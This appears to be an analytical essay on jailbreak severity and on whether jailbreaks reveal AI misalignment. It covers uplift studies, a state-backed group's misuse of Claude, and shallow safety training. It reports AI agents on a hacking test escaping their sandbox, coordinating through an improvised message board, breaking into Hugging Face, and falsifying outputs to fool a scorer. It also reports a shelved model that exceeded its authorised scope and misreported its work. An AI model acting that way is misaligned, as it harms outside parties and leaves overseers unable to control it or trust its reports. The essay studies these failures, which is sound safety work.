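Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits the first group, which is requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station. "High-risk dual use" covers everyday professional work that closely resembles an attack, such as developing exploits or moving through a network after breaking in. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models can already find. The fourth group is benign requests.

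Jailbreaks can be distinguished by the risk of what they unlock. A minor jailbreak usually gives access only to low-risk work, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a single high-risk or prohibited behaviour, such as writing a particular kind of exploit.

Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor. Most of it fits that label, but the exploit doesn't clearly fit, because exploit development is on the list of high-risk activities that Fable is supposed to refuse. On 12 June Anthropic had described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which seems more accurate for that output. Anthropic's best reply is that even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. But that reply only addresses marginal risk, and a jailbreak can get a model to do something it was meant to refuse even if it adds nothing to an attacker's abilities.

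### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic proposed four criteria to separate these questions: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation (how little effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack) and discoverability. The Frontier Model Forum's later draft scale uses much the same criteria.

The table scores the Amazon finding on these criteria, using the Forum's scale of zero to three. The scores are a judgement based on the public facts, and neither organisation has endorsed them.

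| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models produced the same results | 0 |
| Breadth | Worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needed several manual steps | 1 |
| Discoverability | Widely published within days | 3 |

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets the lowest rating, "informational", whatever its other three scores. This is sensible, because even a widely known and easy-to-use technique does little damage if it gives users no new capability.

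It also means that raising the capability score from zero to one can greatly change the total. If the technique had helped Fable find even slightly harder flaws than other models could, the capability score might have been one. The other scores would then have counted, for a total of six out of twelve. The Forum's version reduces this problem by letting capability gain limit the final rating in both directions. But somebody still has to decide how much the jailbreak adds, which is what the government and Anthropic disagreed about.

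Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, to show how a jailbreak's rating can change. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This lower rating is good news, since defenders can use the scanners too. But a rating can also fall because a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, which gives attackers another way to do the same damage.

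Anthropic had begun drafting its criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Techzine noted that OpenAI wasn't listed among the partners and doubted that Chinese developers would ever follow an American standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include both OpenAI and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its scale. Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December, so in early December the industry had a detailed proposal but not yet a standard that a government could use in the next dispute.

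### Novices in the laboratory

Capability gain is harder to measure in biology, where an attacker has to do physical work as well as obtain information. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, in which they compare the results of people who use a model with those of people who don't.

UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

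Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54% in the other group, which is less than three times as high. If only 5% had succeeded, the other group's rate would be about 20%. Either would be a substantial improvement.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. They gave 153 people a series of tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. Four of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

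The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A person can write down every necessary step and still contaminate the cells, misread an instrument, or run out of time. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the hard part of making a biological weapon comes after finding the information. UK AISI checked some of the AI-written protocols in a laboratory and showed that a protocol could work, but not that a novice could carry it out.

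The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With four successes against five, access to a model could multiply the odds of completing the work by anything from about 0.2 to 3. This counts against a model multiplying a novice's odds by 4.7, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

When a project has many steps, a count of finished projects can also miss real improvements. Suppose a project has five steps, and a novice has a 55% chance of completing each. The chance of finishing is about 5%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 8%, and a trial of this size would probably miss the difference. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference could also be due to chance, but an improvement like this would barely change the number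 of finished projects.

UK AISI reports from its internal studies that novices given a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that heavier use caused the success, since more determined novices may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

The studies suggest an upper limit on how much a jailbreak can help a novice, because a jailbroken model can't give more help than the same model would without safeguards. If that help rarely gets a novice through the laboratory work, jailbreaking a mid-2025 model probably added little to the risk from novices. The result doesn't extend to people with laboratory training, who might need help with only one difficult step, or to the more capable models that developers have released since.

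### Attacks on record

In cybersecurity, criminals and spies already use these models, so researchers don't have to rely on simulations. Anthropic's November 2025 report on a group it called GTG-1002 gives the most detailed account. Anthropic concluded that the group was working for the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions.

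The attackers got past Claude's refusal training, the first layer of safeguards. According to Anthropic, they were slowed partly because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Monitoring worked better, though it caught the activity too late for the organisations already breached. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days investigating, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

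This is good evidence that a jailbreak can contribute to real harm. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk, because a state's hackers could have attacked the same organisations without Claude. The model mainly helped the attackers by letting fewer people attack more targets in less time, but nobody outside the group knows how many of the break-ins would have happened anyway.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move through a network after breaking in, which takes more skill.

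The proportion that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The least skilled users employed about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now does technical work that these less skilled attackers couldn't have done alone. If that is right, the marginal risk is larger for them than for GTG-1002, whose members presumably already had considerable skill.

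However, the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and it leaves out cases for which Anthropic had too little detail. The proportion of dangerous users might have risen partly because Anthropic got better at finding them. The published results also don't separate people who jailbroke a model from those whose requests it answered without a jailbreak, so they can't establish how much harm jailbreaks caused. They do show that account monitoring can catch misuse that refusal training lets through, but not how many attackers escaped notice or how much damage the 832 did before Anthropic banned them.

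All these accounts also predate Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to block malware development and movement through networks. A similar study of Fable's first year would be a fairer test of the newer safeguards, especially if Anthropic recorded how each user got help and how long the account lasted.

Other evidence is less detailed. AI Frontiers mentions that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no user account for a provider to study, so the public record is probably most complete for the companies that monitor their users most closely. A provider that published no such cases might have safer models or might not be looking for misuse.

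### Years without a catastrophe

People have been jailbreaking chatbots since soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to a jailbroken model. This is evidence against the most alarming version of the argument, that a jailbreak is all anyone needs to cause a catastrophe. So many people use these models that, if this were true, somebody would probably have caused one by now. An attacker must also need scarcer things, such as skill, materials, patience and the wish to kill large numbers of people.

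But the record is weak evidence about models that could supply some of those missing things. UK AISI first saw models write feasible protocols for difficult biological work in late 2024, so the relevant period is about two years. If catastrophes happened at random once every eight months on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in two years. Two years without a catastrophe therefore make a rate that high unlikely, but they barely help distinguish a risk of 1% a year from a risk of 10%.

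Even those two years may not be representative of what comes next. A biological attack could take months or years to prepare, so one that began with a jailbreak in 2026 might not be visible yet. In cybersecurity, for most of the quiet years, attackers had to supply more of the skill themselves than they do now.

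## Whether jailbreaks show that a model's own aims cannot be made safe

The GTG-1002 hackers who misused Claude supplied the harmful aim themselves. In misalignment, the aim is the model's own. A model has such an aim if it keeps pursuing some result, such as a high score, in ways its developer would have forbidden, even if it has no conscious wish for that result.

Yampolskiy treats jailbreaks as evidence about control in general, arguing that people who can't control today's models have no basis for expecting to control stronger ones. That inference holds only if misuse and misalignment are connected, and it is easy to imagine one without the other.

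A model that is easy to misuse can still behave safely when its user means no harm. An imagined model with no refusal training would explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asked, without a jailbreak. But if asked to tidy a spreadsheet, it would do so, and if a file were missing it would report that and stop. It would be dangerous only when someone wanted to use it for harm. A second model might refuse every harmful request, however cleverly worded, and still be dangerous whoever used it. Asked to get a program through a set of tests, it would delete the tests that the program failed and report success. On a company network, it would use somebody else's password to finish the job sooner.

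Nearly every model gets jailbroken, so learning that someone has jailbroken a particular one is weak evidence about its aims. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims. If testers jailbreak every model with dangerous aims and 99% of the others, learning that they jailbroke this one should raise your estimate only to about 10.1%.

### Why safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs

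Jailbreaks are better evidence about the training methods that all these models share. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they train it on a limited set of examples and rely on it to behave similarly elsewhere. They use this approach to teach models to refuse to help with weapons, and also to teach agents to stay within the limits of a task. If models often fail to refuse unfamiliar versions of harmful requests, we should be less confident that agents will stay within their limits on unfamiliar tasks.

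*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), the best-known account of why refusals fail, proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and some requests bring these goals into conflict in a way that leads the model to comply. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model gets its general abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but its safety training covers much less, so it can carry out some requests that it never learned to refuse.

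Neither cause requires an attacker. If training rewards an agent both for finishing tasks and for respecting limits, the two lessons will conflict when it can't finish a task within those limits. An agent with broad skills can also end up in situations that its developers didn't anticipate when they chose their safety examples.

Safety training can be thin in a more literal way too. A model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, just enough to make the answer open with a refusal. Researchers measure such a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

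*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token *x* with and without safety training. Say that training raises the chance of a refusal as the opening from 5% to 95%. If we count only refusals and everything else, *D* is about 2.65 at that point (with natural logarithms). If the two versions then give the same probabilities for the rest of the answer, *D* is zero from there on, and training has changed nothing about how the model continues once it has started to help.

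Qi and colleagues showed that a model without safety training could be made about as safe as one with it just by making it open with a refusal. They warned that such a model can look safe in pre-release tests and then fail quickly if anything leads it to start its answer differently.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously treats Wei and colleagues' account as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still don't understand well. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but the training method it introduces moves most of the change to a stage where the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. Shallowness therefore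 seems to result from the usual training methods, which developers could change.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined the internal activity of models partway through harmful answers and found a signal that the content was harmful. The signal got clearer as the answer got longer. It was strongest at the markers that normally open the model's turn, and much weaker in the text of the answer itself. A model can therefore carry the information that an answer is harmful and still go on writing it, so the ability to recognise harm is not enough to make it stop. The signal is still useful for monitoring, because a classifier can read it.

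### Rare inputs without an attacker

One reply is that jailbreakers, unlike ordinary users, search for rare inputs. A bridge may fall if somebody saws through the right cable, but that is little reason to expect it to fall under normal traffic. On this view, a jailbreak shows how a model behaves in the worst case a determined person can find, while the danger from misalignment depends on the cases that actually arise in use.

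This reply is good for short conversations but much weaker for agents that work for days. Suppose each step an agent takes has a one-in-a-million chance of being seriously out of bounds. An agent that takes 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of at least one such step, so among 20,000 agents about 200 will take one. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues, on prompts that bring out rare behaviour, also applies when the prompt doesn't come from an attacker.

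If its task is hard enough, an agent can also do a jailbreaker's searching without an attacker. A jailbreaker tries one thing after another until something gets past the safeguards. An agent that can't finish its task by permitted means, and doesn't give up, will also keep trying different things, and sooner or later some of them will be forbidden.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Something like this happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a specified flaw in a program, and its instructions allowed no other method. Some of the agents escaped the environment OpenAI had built to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous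 actions that no human directed".

OpenAI gave access to about 1,300 of the agents' records to two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories.

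Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found a way to work out the flags without exploiting anything. But a published paper about the test led them to expect an automated scorer that would check their method as well as their answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have handed in the flags and received full marks without the attack.

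The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another decided not to harm real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". A few refused and left. This seems similar to the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a model can recognise harm and still not stop, though the mechanism may not be the same.

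The agents showed no sign of hostility. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents had falsified outputs in at least 96 of the records, but wherever Wijk and colleagues could find a stated purpose for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This behavior is far from that of a superintelligence hiding its plans until it is ready to win, but it is still misalignment, because the agents pursued a score by means they had no permission to use and harmed another company.

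OpenAI's figures fit the idea that a hard task can take the place of an attacker. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents happened to coincide. The label fits the incident's scale, but OpenAI also found milder behaviour of the same kind in training runs from May onwards, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

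### Poor coverage and wrong rewards

Part of OpenAI's explanation closely resembles mismatched generalisation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an approved tool. Some of them also began to cooperate through unapproved channels, and the message board was even further from their training conditions. Their skill at cooperating carried over to the new situation without the limits on its use.

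But OpenAI found that training had also rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original and copied it, and the grading system rewarded the result, which made similar cheating more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model. The behaviour was deeply learned and carried over to other situations.

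Jailbreaks are evidence that refusal training has poor coverage, but they reveal very little about whether developers reward the wrong behavior. A developer could extend its refusal training to every subject and style of request and still reward its agents for cheating that it hadn't noticed. Better grading might stop the cheating without making the model any harder to jailbreak. So even if jailbreaks can never be eliminated, developers may still be able to fix what they reward.

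How much each cause contributed is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't run the main model. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and they found its summaries sometimes too favourable to the agents. The explanation therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI had some reason to prefer causes it could fix, but it also published evidence that its training had made the problem worse.

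### Whether jailbreak resistance would have stopped the attack

Better refusal training would probably have done little to stop the agents from attacking Hugging Face, because no person tried to trick them into it. Exploiting software was also their assigned job, so a model that refused all such work would have refused the test.

The agent that changed its mind when it read "GO" is a partial exception, because it gave in to an outside instruction, much as a jailbroken chatbot does. OpenAI is now developing training to make its models distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. If this training works, it might also make the models harder to jailbreak. It would have kept some agents out of the attack, but probably not the ones that started it, since nobody had persuaded them to attack.

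Classifiers could have done much more, because they can detect an attack whether the aim behind it is a person's or the model's own. OpenAI had switched its cyber classifiers off to measure the models' full abilities. Wijk and colleagues didn't test the agents with the classifiers on, but thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. But they would also have blocked much of the test, since OpenAI says they would have flagged high-risk answers to ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. To find out how dangerous a model is, a developer has to run some tests without these safeguards and rely on isolation and monitoring instead.

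According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Claude Opus and Fable were already blocking requests from Hugging Face's investigators, so stricter safeguards on other companies' models would only have hindered the investigators further.

OpenAI's public products also come with standing instructions and surrounding software that encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that this setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. It presumably tested other models, because even its own researchers no longer had access to the main one. If participation had fallen by the same proportion, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. That would be a great improvement, but seven might still have been enough, because a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords and keys and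 shared them with the rest.

The most promising safeguard was designed for misalignment. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Developers have an advantage over an agent that they lack against a human jailbreaker, because they can read much of the agent's reasoning and shut the agent down at any moment.

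Delay is less useful against agents than against people. In Clymer and colleagues' calculation, safeguards reduce harm because some attackers lose patience and give up. An agent won't give up for that reason, and some of OpenAI's agents had budgets that let them run for days. Slowing such an agent down helps only if somebody is watching and uses the time to stop it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

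In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised the model's reports to users, which in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify them.

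These faults concern what the model does for ordinary users who want nothing harmful. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't have corrected either of them.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had improved in one respect, "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. Customers want that improvement, but persistence also drove the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't shown that one change caused the other. Still, we would expect this pattern if a developer taught persistence more successfully than it taught limits, and it is a version of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

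The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is some evidence that jailbreak resistance and alignment can improve together. OpenAI reported that it was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. However, OpenAI had worked on both problems, so this doesn't show that either improvement caused the other. GPT-6.1 Astra would be more informative if it was as hard to jailbreak as GPT-6 Astra but worse at staying within scope, because it would then be a real, rather than hypothetical, example of a model that resists jailbreaks but can't be trusted.

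The shelving also shows that a developer can sometimes catch misalignment before release and act on it, at considerable loss to itself. But the developer may not be able to remove the fault, and catching it depends on the fault appearing in tests. The ExploitGym agents wrote down their plans to fool the scorer in fairly plain language, so monitors could have caught them. A model that behaved well whenever it was observed would be much harder to catch, and counting its jailbreaks wouldn't help.
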